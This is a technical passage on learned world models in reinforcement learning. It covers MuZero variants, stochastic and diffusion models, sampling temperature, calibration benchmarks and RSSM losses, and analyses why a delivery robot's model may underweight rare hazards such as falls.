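Later studies of MuZero's learned model are consistent with this account. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model evaluates unseen policies poorly, which limits how far planning can improve on the current policy. The policy network reduces this problem by steering the search towards actions where the model is more accurate. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded hidden states back into board positions in Gomoku, a game of five in a row. In the search tree examined, the decoded positions were accurate for valid states but blurry for impossible ones, such as those after the game had ended. MuZero still played at a superhuman level. This is reassuring for the positions its policy normally reaches, but changing the policy makes the search more likely to reach positions where the model is inaccurate.

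### Adding chance to the search

If the model can branch on chance, the search no longer has to treat different outcomes as one state. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021), Ozair, Li and colleagues used discrete codes to represent an action's possible effects and searched over both actions and codes. Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues then built this idea into Stochastic MuZero, introduced in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022).

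Stochastic MuZero splits each transition in two. The action first leads deterministically to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the next roll of the dice. The model then predicts the probability of each possible chance outcome, and the afterstate and the sampled outcome together determine the next state. The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search chooses actions as MuZero does, and chance nodes, where it samples an outcome from the predicted probabilities. The outcomes don't have to be labeled in advance, because during training an encoder network maps the next observation to one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict the code.

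Schrittwieser's post about the system (2022) reports that it matched MuZero at Go, where it learned only one chance outcome. In backgammon it learned 21 outcomes, one for each distinct roll of two dice, and beat the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg with a much smaller search. It also strongly outperformed MuZero at 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports an average score of about 510,000 for the system and describes this as comparable to other learning algorithms, while Schrittwieser describes it as better than earlier agents that had access to the game's simulator. These results show that the model can learn chance outcomes from experience, but they are weak evidence about hazards, because even the least likely roll in backgammon has a probability of 1 in 36.

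A stochastic model also needs a suitable loss. Voelcker and colleagues show that the usual MuZero loss penalises a model for the variance of its own sampled values. Suppose training compares the value of one imagined crossing with that of one independently sampled real crossing. A model with the correct fall probability incurs a variance penalty of about 4,000. A model that omits the fall has no variance, and its error in the mean adds only (1 + 1.001)², or about 4, to the loss. Training therefore strongly favours the model without falls. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several samples from the model and subtracting an estimate of the variance. The correction improved performance on simulated humanoid tasks with a MuZero-style loss, but had less effect on tasks with a simulated dog. If falls occur once in a thousand crossings, most small batches of samples would contain none,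 so the variance estimate would be very noisy.

Stochastic MuZero did not adjust its loss for this. However, its encoder supplies the outcome that actually occurred during training, so the model's value after a real fall is compared with the return after that fall. This probably avoids much of the penalty.

The search can still miss a fall that the model has learned perfectly. Fifty sampled outcomes after "shortcut" will probably include no fall, in which case their average value is +1. Rezende and colleagues instead computed the value of a chance node by weighting each outcome's value by its predicted probability. With weights of 0.999 and 0.001, this always gives −1.001 once the search has evaluated the fall.

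## Choosing a model that can predict several distinct outcomes

A search can weight a fall by its probability only if the model represents the fall as a separate outcome. Mixtures of Gaussians, categorical codes and diffusion models can all do this. They differ in how much compute they need, how they miss rare outcomes, and whether a builder can read the probability of a fall directly from the model or has to estimate it by sampling.

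### Mixtures of Gaussians

A mixture-density network outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each. The density it gives to a next state z is

p(z) = w₁N(z; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + w_K N(z; μ_K, σ_K²),

where the weights are positive and sum to 1. To draw a sample, the program picks one Gaussian with probability equal to its weight and then draws from that Gaussian. For the delivery robot, two components are enough: one at height 1 with weight 0.999 and one at height 0 with weight 0.001. About one draw in a thousand is then a fall, and the robot never hovers in between. The builder can also read the probability of a fall straight from the second weight. All this costs one pass through the network and a few extra outputs.

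Training may leave falls covered by a broad Gaussian component, say with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, that also covers other unusual data. If real falls vary in height by about 0.01, using this component instead of one fitted closely to falls increases the loss by only about 4 nats per fall, or 0.004 nats per crossing. Half of the draws from the broad Gaussian are above 0.5. If the reward head classifies those as safe, the effective probability of a fall drops from 0.001 to 0.0005, almost exactly the break-even rate.

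If a log contains only one fall, a mixture component can centre on it and shrink its standard deviation towards zero, which raises the likelihood without limit. The model then generates the same fall every time it predicts one. Builders usually set a minimum standard deviation to prevent this.

Even a well-trained component can vanish at the sampling stage. Many programs sample with a temperature τ, which means that they divide the logarithm of each weight by τ and rescale the weights to sum to 1. With two components, the odds of a fall become

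(0.001/0.999)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 the model samples from its learned probabilities. The fall has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ at τ = 0.5 and about 10⁻³⁰ at τ = 0.1. Temperatures above 1 increase this probability, to about 0.0025 at τ = 1.15.

### Temperature and the Doom experiment

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) showed how temperature can affect an agent trained inside a learned model. The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which it had to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

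"World Models" first recorded 10,000 games of random play. An encoder compressed each frame to a code of 64 numbers, and a recurrent mixture-density network learned to predict the next code and whether the player would die. A small controller, with 1,088 parameters, then evolved entirely inside the game simulated by this network.

In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in certain ways. These movements don't work in the real game, so this is model exploitation, as in Singh's walking robots. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the network's hidden state as an input, so it could search for movements that pushed the model's internal state in a favourable direction.

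Low temperature produced harmless monsters by another route. At τ = 0.1 they did not shoot whatever the agent did, because sampling never jumped to the component in which a fireball forms. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
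| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two models with the lowest temperatures (τ) gave nearly perfect imagined scores, but real scores slightly below random play. At τ = 1, the imagined score was about a third higher than the real score. The best real score came at τ = 1.15, where the imagined game was harder than the real one and the player sometimes died in it for no visible reason. At τ = 1.30, the real score was lower but varied much less from game to game.

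These results are not enough to recommend raising the temperature in general. The ± figures describe variation between games, not how much the scores would change if the controllers were retrained. Fireballs are also common in Doom, so random play had recorded plenty of them. Temperature distorts the rarest outcomes most. Setting τ = 1.15 multiplies a probability of 0.001 by about 2.5 and a probability of 0.00001 by about 4.5. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting because they had real scores to compare, but a team whose failures are falls down real stairs can't tune the temperature that way.

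### Categorical codes

DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, the second and third generations of Dreamer, replace the Gaussians with categorical variables, commonly 32 variables with 32 classes each. During training, an encoder receives the real next image and picks a class for each variable. The dynamics network receives only the history and the action, and predicts a probability for every class. If the dynamics network gave probability q to the class the encoder picked, the loss is about −ln q. During imagination there is no next image, so the model samples classes from the predicted probabilities.

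A variable with one class for "on the floor" and another for "fallen" represents the two outcomes separately, and the builder can read the probability of a fall directly. Sampling takes a single pass. The loss is a form of likelihood, so training corrects errors in small probabilities as weakly as before.

Using several variables can also cause errors, because the model samples them independently given the history and the action. This does no harm if one variable marks the fall and later steps fill in the rest. But suppose that a fall changes two variables and that the model gives each change a probability of 0.001. Both changes then occur together in only one draw in a million, while one draw in 500 contains just one of them and represents neither a crossing nor a fall. The training loss penalizes such a code by only about 0.008 nats per crossing.

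DreamerV3 also mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into each prediction. With 32 classes, the probability of a class becomes

0.99 × (network's probability) + 0.01/32.

This keeps every probability above zero, so the loss can't become infinite when an unexpected class occurs. It also sets a floor of 0.0003125, unrelated to any real hazard. If the network has learned nothing about falls and gives them a probability of zero, the mix raises it to that floor. The shortcut is then worth about +0.37, and the robot takes it. With 16 classes instead of 32, the floor would be 0.000625 and the shortcut would be worth −0.25, so the robot would go round it, even if the shortcut were perfectly safe.

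The floor also applies to every unused class. If the network is otherwise certain, the uniform part changes at least one of the 32 variables in about 27 per cent of imagined steps. A 16-step rollout contains about five such changes, and most of them don't resemble any real event. They may make a policy more tolerant of noise, but they don't show that the rollouts cover hazards.

### Diffusion and flow models

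Most recent video world models use diffusion, which generates an image by removing noise from it. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, set out the procedure. Training starts with a recorded next frame x₀ and adds Gaussian noise ε in many small steps,

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ ε,

where βₜ sets the amount of noise at step t. A network receives the noisy frame and the step number, along with the past frames and the action if it is to serve as a world model. It predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a frame, the program starts from pure noise, asks the network for an estimate, removes part of the estimated noise and repeats until the frame is clean. The finished frame joins the history, and the next prediction begins.

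Flow models are closely related to diffusion models. They mix the frame x₀ and the noise ε along a straight line, xₛ = (1 − s)x₀ + sε, and the network learns the direction from one to the other.

In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) trained Atari agents inside a diffusion model called DIAMOND. Much larger systems have since adopted the method. According to Mei and colleagues, most current video models run a transformer on compressed frames, because diffusion on raw pixels takes too much compute at high resolution.

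Squared error blurs the outcomes together when a network predicts the next state in one go, but not here, because the network estimates an average given a noisy version of the answer. In a flow model of the robot's height, the input at s = 1 is pure noise, so the best estimate is the overall average of 0.999. As s shrinks, the noisy height gives more information about which outcome it came from. A noisy height of 0 implies a 0.2 per cent chance of a fall at s = 0.5, a 75 per cent chance at s = 0.2 and near certainty at s = 0.1. The sampler therefore moves towards one outcome or the other.

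The starting noise determines which outcome a flow model generates. In this one-number example, an exact flow maps every starting value below −3.09 to a fall and every other value to a safe crossing. About 0.1 per cent of Gaussian draws lie below −3.09, which matches the true probability of a fall.

A sampler that takes a few long steps can miss the fall even if the network is perfect. The next table shows the results for the same example with equal steps, counting any final height below 0.5 as a fall:

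| Denoising steps | Probability of a fall | Estimated value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0.00009 | +0.82 |
| 16 | 0.0007 | −0.36 |
| Exact flow | 0.001 | −1.001 |

With one step, the sampler returns the average height of 0.999 every time. With four, it maps most of the starting values that should lead to a fall to safe crossings instead. Alonso and colleagues saw the one-step effect in the Atari game Boxing, where the unpredictable opponent was blurred with one step and sharp with several, and they settled on three. Dreamer 4 uses four steps per frame, but its network also trains on long steps, so its error may be smaller than the table's. A builder can check for this error by sampling from the same model with four steps and with 64, then comparing how often the robot falls.

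With 16 denoising steps per frame, a 16-frame rollout takes 256 passes through the network, compared with 16 for a categorical model, and a fall is expected only about once in a thousand such rollouts. The usual sampling procedure also does not provide the probability of the sample it draws. One remedy that adds little computation is a separate output that predicts the hazard as a yes-or-no event, as Ha and Schmidhuber's network did for the player's death. This output gives the hazard's probability directly, though it may disagree with the generated frames.

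### Guidance and heavy tails

Many video generators also change the learned probabilities deliberately, through classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step the network makes one prediction with the instruction or action c and one without it, and the sampler then exaggerates the difference. With guidance strength w, it draws outcomes roughly in proportion to

p(x | c)^w × p(x)^(1−w).

A guidance weight of w = 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. At w = 2, the result depends on how common falls are across all training clips. If falls make up 1 per cent of clips, the shortcut's fall probability drops from 0.001 to about 0.0001. If they make up 0.01 per cent, the probability instead rises to about 0.01. Guidance makes the outcome more typical of the instruction, which usually makes the video cleaner but can make the estimated risk badly wrong.

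*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) tested video generators on chance events with known probabilities. In the one generator whose guidance could be varied, weaker guidance spread the videos over more outcomes but also produced more videos with no readable result.

A fall is a separate outcome, but other hazards are extreme values of an ordinary quantity, such as the force of a collision. If large forces are much more common than under a Gaussian, the distribution has a heavy tail. A value above 5 has a probability of about 3 in 10 million under a standard Gaussian and about 0.8 per cent under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A network that starts from Gaussian noise has to stretch the most extreme noise values greatly to produce the largest forces, and it has very few examples to learn this from.

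Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, therefore replaced the Gaussian noise with Student-t noise in both the noising and the denoising process. The number of degrees of freedom controls the tail: a low number makes it heavier, and a high number brings it close to a Gaussian. *Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) removed the need to set this by hand by learning the noise distribution from the data. It compared three kinds of noise on a weather dataset of 100,000 samples, using errors in how often extreme precipitation occurred and how extreme it was:

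| Noise | Frequency error | Magnitude error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.969 | 0.246 |
| Student-t | 0.886 | 0.148 |
| Learned | 0.755 | 0.063 |

Learned noise cut the magnitude error by 74 per cent but the frequency error by only 22 per cent. Heavier noise seems to improve a model's predictions of the size of extremes more than its predictions of their frequency. These results also come from precipitation maps, which are quite different from a robot's rollouts.

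Heavier-tailed noise also doesn't make a separate outcome more likely. With Student-t noise and three degrees of freedom, the exact flow would assign the fall to starting values below −10.2, instead of below −3.09 as with Gaussian noise, and the probability would still be 0.001. A builder therefore has a reason to try heavier-tailed noise for collision forces, but much less reason to try it for a fall that the model already represents as a separate outcome.

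### Drawing a fall and giving it the right probability

Wu and colleagues point out that a generator can render a rare event without assigning it a reliable probability. A prompted collision can serve as a training case, but deciding whether to take the shortcut requires knowing how likely a collision is.

Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *PAWBench*, measured the two abilities separately in eleven video generators. They made 50 videos of each of 50 scenes, always from the same starting image and instruction. In 25 of the scenes, such as a coin toss, the true probabilities are known. There they computed the total variation distance,

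TV = ½ Σ |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|,

where p̂ᵢ is the share of videos that show outcome i and pᵢ is its true probability. This is the amount of probability in the wrong place. In the other 25 scenes, such as rolling a bowling ball, only the set of possible outcomes is known, so they measured coverage, the share of those outcomes that appeared at least once.

The average distance was 0.31, whereas sampling noise alone produced an average below 0.092 in 99 per cent of simulations. Higher coverage did not mean better calibration. LTX-2.3 had the highest coverage, 72 per cent, with a distance of 0.30, although only 6 of its 25 calibration scenes had enough readable videos to count. Cosmos 3 Super had the lowest distance, 0.21, and covered 55 per cent. Doubling the number of videos to 100 uncovered more outcomes in three of the four generators tested but hardly changed the distance, because drawing more samples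 does not change a model's probabilities.

Changing the mix of training examples did not solve the problem either. Pu and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of one generator on videos of a pencil falling left or right, with left falls making up 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the videos. An upright pencil should fall left half the time and a pencil leaning left should always fall left, but none of the versions got both right. At 80 per cent, the leaning pencil always fell left, but the upright one also fell left in nearly every video. This suggests that adding videos of falls could raise the robot's predicted risk on dry floors as well as wet ones, unless the model also learns what distinguishes them.

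*CaliBench* includes a test of one uncommon outcome with a known probability: a roulette ball should land on green once in 37 spins, or 2.7 per cent of the time. Sadeghi and colleagues generated 32 videos with each of six models:

| Model | Videos with a readable result | Green |
|---|---|---|
| WAN-2.7 | 22 | 3 |
| SeeDance-2.0 | 27 | 4 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 31 | 0 |
| Veo 3.1 | 21 | 1 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 7 | 1 |
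| Cosmos3-Super | 12 | 6 |

So generators do not always drop rare outcomes. Three of the six drew green far too often, and a statistical test rejected the true roulette probabilities for all three. HappyHorse drew no green, but a perfectly calibrated model would do the same in 43 per cent of such samples. The same generators could also omit outcomes, as when Veo 3.1 rolled the same face of a die in every video.

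A builder who wants to run this kind of test on a fall has to change it in several ways. Total variation distance is nearly blind to the fall, because a model that omits it completely has a distance of only 0.001. Sadeghi and colleagues also used the chi-squared statistic,

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)²/Eᵢ,

which compares observed counts O with expected counts E. Dividing by the expected count gives rare outcomes more influence. In 10,000 imagined crossings with no falls, the missing ten falls contribute 10 to the statistic, enough to reject the true rate.

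The judge's accuracy matters more as the event gets rarer. Sadeghi and colleagues used a vision-language model to classify each result, and it agreed with a human on 93.8 per cent of a sample of 162 videos. If 10 of 10,000 videos show real falls, a judge that mistakes 1 per cent of safe crossings for falls will add about 100 false ones. A direct measurement, such as the robot's predicted tilt, is safer where the model provides one. Unreadable videos need a separate count because a fall involves fast motion and may come out garbled more often than a smooth crossing. If so, discarding garbled videos would lead to an underestimate of the risk.

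The number of draws needed depends on the decision. Suppose the builder wants to know whether the model's fall rate is above the break-even rate of about 0.0005. In 20,000 draws, a model at that rate produces about 10 falls on average, and a model at the true rate of 0.001 produces about 20. If the builder treats 16 or more falls as evidence of the higher rate, the test gives a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time and detects the true rate about 84 per cent of the time. Testing this one situation takes nearly 12 times as many videos as the whole of *CaliBench*. With a mixture or a categorical model, the builder can often read the fall rate from the output instead.

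The builder still needs recorded crossings to check whether the model predicts a higher risk of falling in the right places. A calibration curve groups the crossings by predicted probability of a fall and plots the actual fall rate in each group, which should match the prediction. A group with predictions near 0.001 needs about 10,000 crossings to contain ten falls. But if the overall fall rate is 0.001, a model that predicts 0.001 for every crossing passes this test, even if half of the wet crossings and none of the dry ones end in a fall. A proper score, such as average squared error, distinguishes this model from one that predicts 0.5 on wet floors and 0 on dry ones. The constant prediction has an error of 0.000999, compared with 0.0005 for the other model. Separate calibration curves for wet and dry floors would also show the difference, provided that someone recorded which floors were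 wet.

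## Keeping small and infrequent hazards in the latent state

A model that can represent several outcomes will still miss a hazard if its latent state omits the cause, such as a toy at the top of the stairs that can tip a delivery robot over the edge.

### The RSSM loss term by term

An RSSM's encoder and dynamics network each output a distribution over the latent variables z. The encoder computes the posterior q(z | h, x) from the current image x and a recurrent state h that summarises the earlier steps and actions. The dynamics network computes the prior p(z | h) from h alone, and this prior is used to generate every imagined state after the first.

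Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give the DreamerV3 loss for one step as

−ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z) + max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]) + 0.1 × max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)]).

The first term measures how well a decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state. The next two measure how well the model predicts the reward r and the variable c, which indicates whether the episode continues. All three train the encoder to keep the information needed for these tasks.

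The KL divergence measures how far the prior is from the posterior. If the posterior puts all its probability on one code, the KL is −ln of the probability that the prior gave to that code. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the quantity inside it as a constant. The first KL term therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, which trains the model to predict. The second moves the posterior towards the prior, which penalizes the encoder for keeping anything the model cannot predict.

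If toys come into view in 1 frame in 500 and the prior has learned that rate, encoding a toy in the latent state gives a KL of −ln(1/500), or 6.2 nats. At a weight of 0.1, this adds about 0.6 to the part of the loss that trains the encoder. Encoding the toy therefore lowers the loss only if the three prediction terms together improve by more than 0.6.

### Counting pixels

A toy that covers 2 × 2 pixels of a 64 × 64 colour image takes up 4 of 4,096 pixels, or 12 of 12,288 numbers, which is about 0.1 per cent. Suppose the reconstruction loss is the sum of squared errors, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the toy differs from the floor by 0.5 in each of its 12 numbers. Omitting the toy then adds 12 × 0.25 = 3 to the loss. If the typical error in the rest of the image is 0.03, the background adds 12,276 × 0.0009, or about 11. Reducing that error to 0.0256 would lower the loss by as much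 as drawing the toy.

The effect is stronger when the hazard is also rare. If a toy appears in 1 frame in 500, drawing it correctly reduces the average loss per frame by only 3/500 = 0.006. The model can get the same reduction by lowering the typical background error from 0.03 to 0.02999, so drawing the carpet slightly more sharply again competes with drawing the toy for capacity.

A model can leave a faint hazard out of its latent state even if capacity is unlimited. If a film of water changes the same 12 numbers by only 0.1 each, reconstructing it lowers the loss by 0.12 per frame, while encoding it adds 0.6. Most of that 0.6 comes in the first frame, when the film is unexpected, but the 0.12 reduction recurs in every frame. The film would therefore have to stay in view for about five frames before encoding it reduced the total loss.

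Two controlled studies support the argument about size. *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2024) trained Dreamer to reach a target with a simulated arm and varied the target's apparent size. When the target was less than about 5 pixels in diameter, the model represented its position poorly and the arm struggled to reach it. The value network predicted these poor results. An obstacle missing from the latent state would be worse in this respect, because nothing in that state would lower the predicted value.

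In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) placed a large and a small shape on random video backgrounds and trained DreamerV3 without reward. They then used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from the latent state, to identify the small shape from four possibilities. The probe was correct only 40 per cent of the time at encoding and 25 per cent, the chance rate, after 15 imagined steps. DreamerV3 retained the larger shape better.

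Small size did less harm when the background was plain. Zhang and colleagues also halved the height and width of the walking figures in two control tasks, and DreamerV3 earned about the same return as before on plain backgrounds. Those figures were still far larger than a 2 × 2 toy, but the result suggests that competition from the rest of the image matters as well as pixel count. Neither study tested rare objects, so the combined effect of size and rarity is still only inferred from the loss.

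### Free bits and the surprising step

The loss uses free bits, a floor of 1 nat on each KL term, so a term has no gradient when its KL is below 1 nat. Without this floor, training could settle on a latent state that is easy to predict because it contains very little information. Hafner and colleagues use it to concentrate training on the prediction terms once the KL is small.

Whether a rare surprise still affects training depends on where the program applies the floor. Suppose the toy's appearance gives one step in a batch of 1,000 a KL of 7, and the other 999 steps each have a KL of 0.5. The average is about 0.51.

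| Where the floor applies | Does the KL of the surprising step have a gradient? |
|---|---|
| To each step | Yes, because 7 is above 1 |
| To the batch average | No, because 0.51 is below 1 |
| To each latent variable | Yes if one variable has a KL of 7; no if ten have 0.7 each |

In Hafner and colleagues' formula, the maximum is inside the sum over steps, so the floor applies to each step. The reinforcement-learning library TorchRL offers the same version in *torchrl.objectives.categorical_kl_terms*, which sums the KL over the latent variables before applying the floor. PyTorch's documentation says this matches the reference DreamerV3 code. The library also contains alternatives. According to the documentation, its loss for the first Dreamer has a setting, off by default, that applies the floor after averaging, and another loss has a floor described as the "minimum KL per categorical". The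 reference DreamerV3 code continues to change, and PyTorch warns that its presets can differ from the paper, so it is worth checking the version in use.

The per-step floor preserves the gradient from a surprise, but it can inflate the probability of a rare event. Let q be the prior's probability that a toy appears, in a scene where everything else is predictable. When no toy appears, the KL is −ln(1 − q), which is below the floor of 1 for any q under 0.63, so training does not lower q. When a toy appears, the KL is −ln q, and training raises q until this falls to 1. The estimate therefore rises to about 0.37, however rare toys are.

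Real images usually contain other unpredictable details. If these add 0.9 nats to every step, the loss is lowest when q is about 0.10, and if they add 1 nat or more, it is lowest when q equals the true probability. The inflation is therefore most likely in clean simulations, where a builder should compare predicted and recorded hazard rates.

### An obstacle that fades during the rollout

A world model can encode an obstacle in its latent state when the obstacle is in the camera image, then lose it during the rollout. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured this in CARLA, a driving simulator, in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*. They trained an RSSM on 96,000 frames of expert driving and added a head trained to detect obstacles from posterior states. For 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, they started a rollout from the posterior at the encounter and applied the frozen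 head to the imagined states.

The AUC in the table is the probability that the head gives a random obstacle sequence a higher score than a random clear one, so 0.5 is chance. Separation is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

| State | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| 1 imagined step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| 5 imagined steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| 10 imagined steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
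| 15 imagined steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

With 200 sequences, a fall from 0.85 to 0.71 is unlikely to be sampling noise. But Kwon and colleagues trained the model from only one random seed, so the size of the fall could be quite different with another seed.

The cause is also uncertain. Nearly half of the loss in separation occurs at the first imagined step. The head was trained only on posteriors, so it may fail partly because priors encode the obstacle differently. Kwon and colleagues argue that a fixed mismatch would lower the AUC only once, but the AUC kept falling. This is reasonable, though the mismatch could also grow as the rollout drifts. They also had no true labels for the imagined steps, so they could not check whether the obstacle should still have been in view.

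When the planner received the obstacles' coordinates from the simulator, the car avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 episodes. In a test without the coordinates, it avoided none of nine. That test removed six mechanisms at once, including the penalty for staying in the obstacle's path, so the comparison does not show that the fading signal caused the collisions. Changing the planner's preferences to disfavour latent states with obstacles did not help. Disagreement among five transition heads gave no warning, with an AUC of 0.52.

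### A hazard that has never cost reward

Training a latent state only to predict reward, value and policy, as MuZero does, stops the carpet from competing with the toy for capacity, but it can also remove the only training signal for encoding the toy. If the toy tips the robot over on 1 pass in 100 and the log contains 40 passes, there is a 67 per cent chance that the log contains no falls from which the model could learn that the toy matters.

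In such a log, passing the toy brings the same rewards and returns as crossing an empty landing. If the policy also acts the same way in both situations, merging them in the latent state gives the same loss as separating them, so a latent state with limited capacity may encode something else instead. A reconstruction loss would at least weakly favor encoding the toy before it has caused any harm.

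Cost heads predict a safety cost separately from the reward, which keeps the cost of a fall from being obscured by a large task reward. But if the log contains no costs, the head has no examples to learn from, as happened with falls in Singh's walking robots.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct fix is to weight the hazard's pixels more heavily in the reconstruction loss. With a weight of 100, omitting the toy would add 300 to the loss instead of 3, far more than the 11 from the background. Ferraro and colleagues tried this with target positions, which Dreamer received as coordinates that contribute as little to the loss as a single pixel. Very high weights improved the reconstruction enough for the agent to learn the task, but the best weight varied with the environment.

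Masked reconstruction keeps irrelevant content from competing with small hazards for space in the latent state. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) does this by filtering that content out of the images the decoder has to reproduce. A person or a segmentation program has to select what is relevant. If the selection leaves out a small hazard, such as a toy, the model loses even the weak training signal that full reconstruction provides for encoding it.

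*Masked World Models for Visual Control* (2022) uses an autoencoder to learn visual detail and trains a separate dynamics model on top of it. In example rollouts, the combined model predicted the position of a red target block that DreamerV2 lost. The dynamics model also dropped blue and orange blocks that were irrelevant to the task, although the autoencoder had captured them. It could drop a toy in the same way if the toy had never affected the task.

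Object-centric models give each object its own latent state, so a small object does not have to share one code with the whole scene. Ferraro and colleagues compared the object-centric model FOCUS with Dreamer and found that FOCUS was slightly more successful and located targets and objects slightly more accurately. This advantage depends on the model finding the object, and Wang and colleagues warn that such models may miss rare or hidden objects.

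Training without reconstruction has helped with small objects, though not consistently. *Dreaming* (2020) outperformed the original Dreamer on five manipulation tasks in which Dreamer lost the key object. The two performed about equally on manipulation tasks with larger objects, and Dreaming did worse on three of four locomotion tasks. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes the same "object vanishing" in Dreamer, for example with a small ball the agent must catch in a cup.

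StarWM keeps reconstruction but uses an attention map to choose which parts of the image enter the latent state. By default, the map learns from two signals: which regions reveal the agent's action, and which stay consistent from frame to frame. In the test with two shapes, a probe identified the small one about 99 per cent of the time at encoding and 92 per cent after 15 imagined steps.

A stationary toy is a harder case, because the robot's actions do not move it until they touch. Zhang and colleagues tested a fixed target that an arm had to reach, with either continuous video or unrelated random frames in the background. The table gives the average return over three seeds:

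| Model | Continuous video | Random frames |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, full reconstruction | 881 | 450 |
| R2-Dreamer, no reconstruction | 947 | 66 |
| StarWM | 391 | 690 |
| StarWM with a reward signal | 789 | 657 |

A robot's camera produces something much closer to continuous video, on which the default StarWM did worse than the unmodified DreamerV3. Continuous video is itself consistent from frame to frame, so it draws the attention map away from the target. Adding a reward signal recovered most of the lost performance, but that signal could not help with a toy that had never reduced the reward.

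For a known hazard, a separate hazard head is probably the best first choice. It predicts a label such as "toy near the stairs", which can be true even when the crossing ends safely. In a frame with a toy, a head that always predicts the base rate of 1 in 500 has a loss of 6.2 nats, about twice the reconstruction loss from omitting the toy. For the faint film of water, the head's loss is also 6.2 nats, but the reconstruction loss from omitting the water is only 0.12.

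The head helps the latent state only if its gradient reaches the encoder. In code derived from DreamerV2 on Hugging Face, a configuration list determines which heads shape the latent state. A head missing from that list still learns to predict its label, but a stop-gradient prevents it from changing what the encoder keeps.

Even a connected head does not ensure the hazard survives a rollout. The CARLA head separated posteriors almost perfectly on its training data, but the signal still faded in imagination. A builder could also train the head on states several steps into a rollout, using the recorded actions and the labels for those later steps. This would directly train the transition model to carry the hazard forward. Kwon and colleagues suggest attention-based or object-centric transitions instead, but did not test them. Token-based models often predict with attention, but many first compress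 each image with an autoencoder trained by reconstruction, where the pixel-count problem can still arise.

### A probe test for the latent state

A developer can find where the hazard signal disappears by repeating the CARLA measurement with better controls. The first step is to freeze the world model and train a probe to detect the hazard from posterior states. Test sequences should come from separate episodes, preferably from separate days, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising the episode or day instead of the hazard.

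The builder then starts rollouts from the test posteriors and feeds in the recorded actions. The recording shows whether the hazard was present after 1, 5, 10 or 15 steps, which provides the labels that the CARLA study lacked. At each horizon, the builder applies the original probe and trains a new one on imagined states from other episodes.

| Posterior probe | Same probe on imagined states | New probe on imagined states | Likely location of the problem |
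|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | The encoder |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The transition model |
| Good | Poor | Good | Heads that learned only from posteriors |
| Good | Good | Good | The reward head, the critic or the planner |

If the transition model is at fault, it helps to compare free-running rollouts with "posterior-informed" ones, in which every one-step prediction starts from a new posterior. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) makes this distinction. If the hazard disappears only in free-running rollouts, the model loses it over several steps, perhaps because the rollout drifts back towards familiar latent regions. If the hazard is already missing after one step, a shorter rollout will not solve the problem.

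The test also works for hazards the camera cannot show. A 2026 workshop paper listed on Hugging Face describes a world model that predicted perfect walking even when friction changed. In this case, the probe's label would be the measured friction, and the test sequences should include both dry and slippery floors.

The builder should score the probe by AUC, because accuracy would favour a probe that always outputs "no toy". But a probe with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. A probe that detects 90 per cent of toys and wrongly reports a toy in 5 per cent of the frames without one looks good on a balanced test set. If only 1 frame in 500 contained a toy, about 3.5 per cent of its alarms would be real.

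## Giving more weight to rare or decision-critical transitions

Even if the latent state encodes the toy or the wet floor, the training signal may be too weak for the model to link either one to falls. A builder can strengthen the signal by multiplying the loss on each fall by a weight w, or by sampling falls w times as often. Both methods require a log that contains some falls.

### How a weight changes the learned probability

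If the true probability of a fall is p and the model predicts q, the weighted expected loss is

−wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Setting its derivative to zero gives q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p), or

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

The weight therefore multiplies the odds of a fall by w. With p = 0.001 and w = 100, the model learns a probability of about 0.091, and the shortcut's apparent value drops from −1.001 to about −181.

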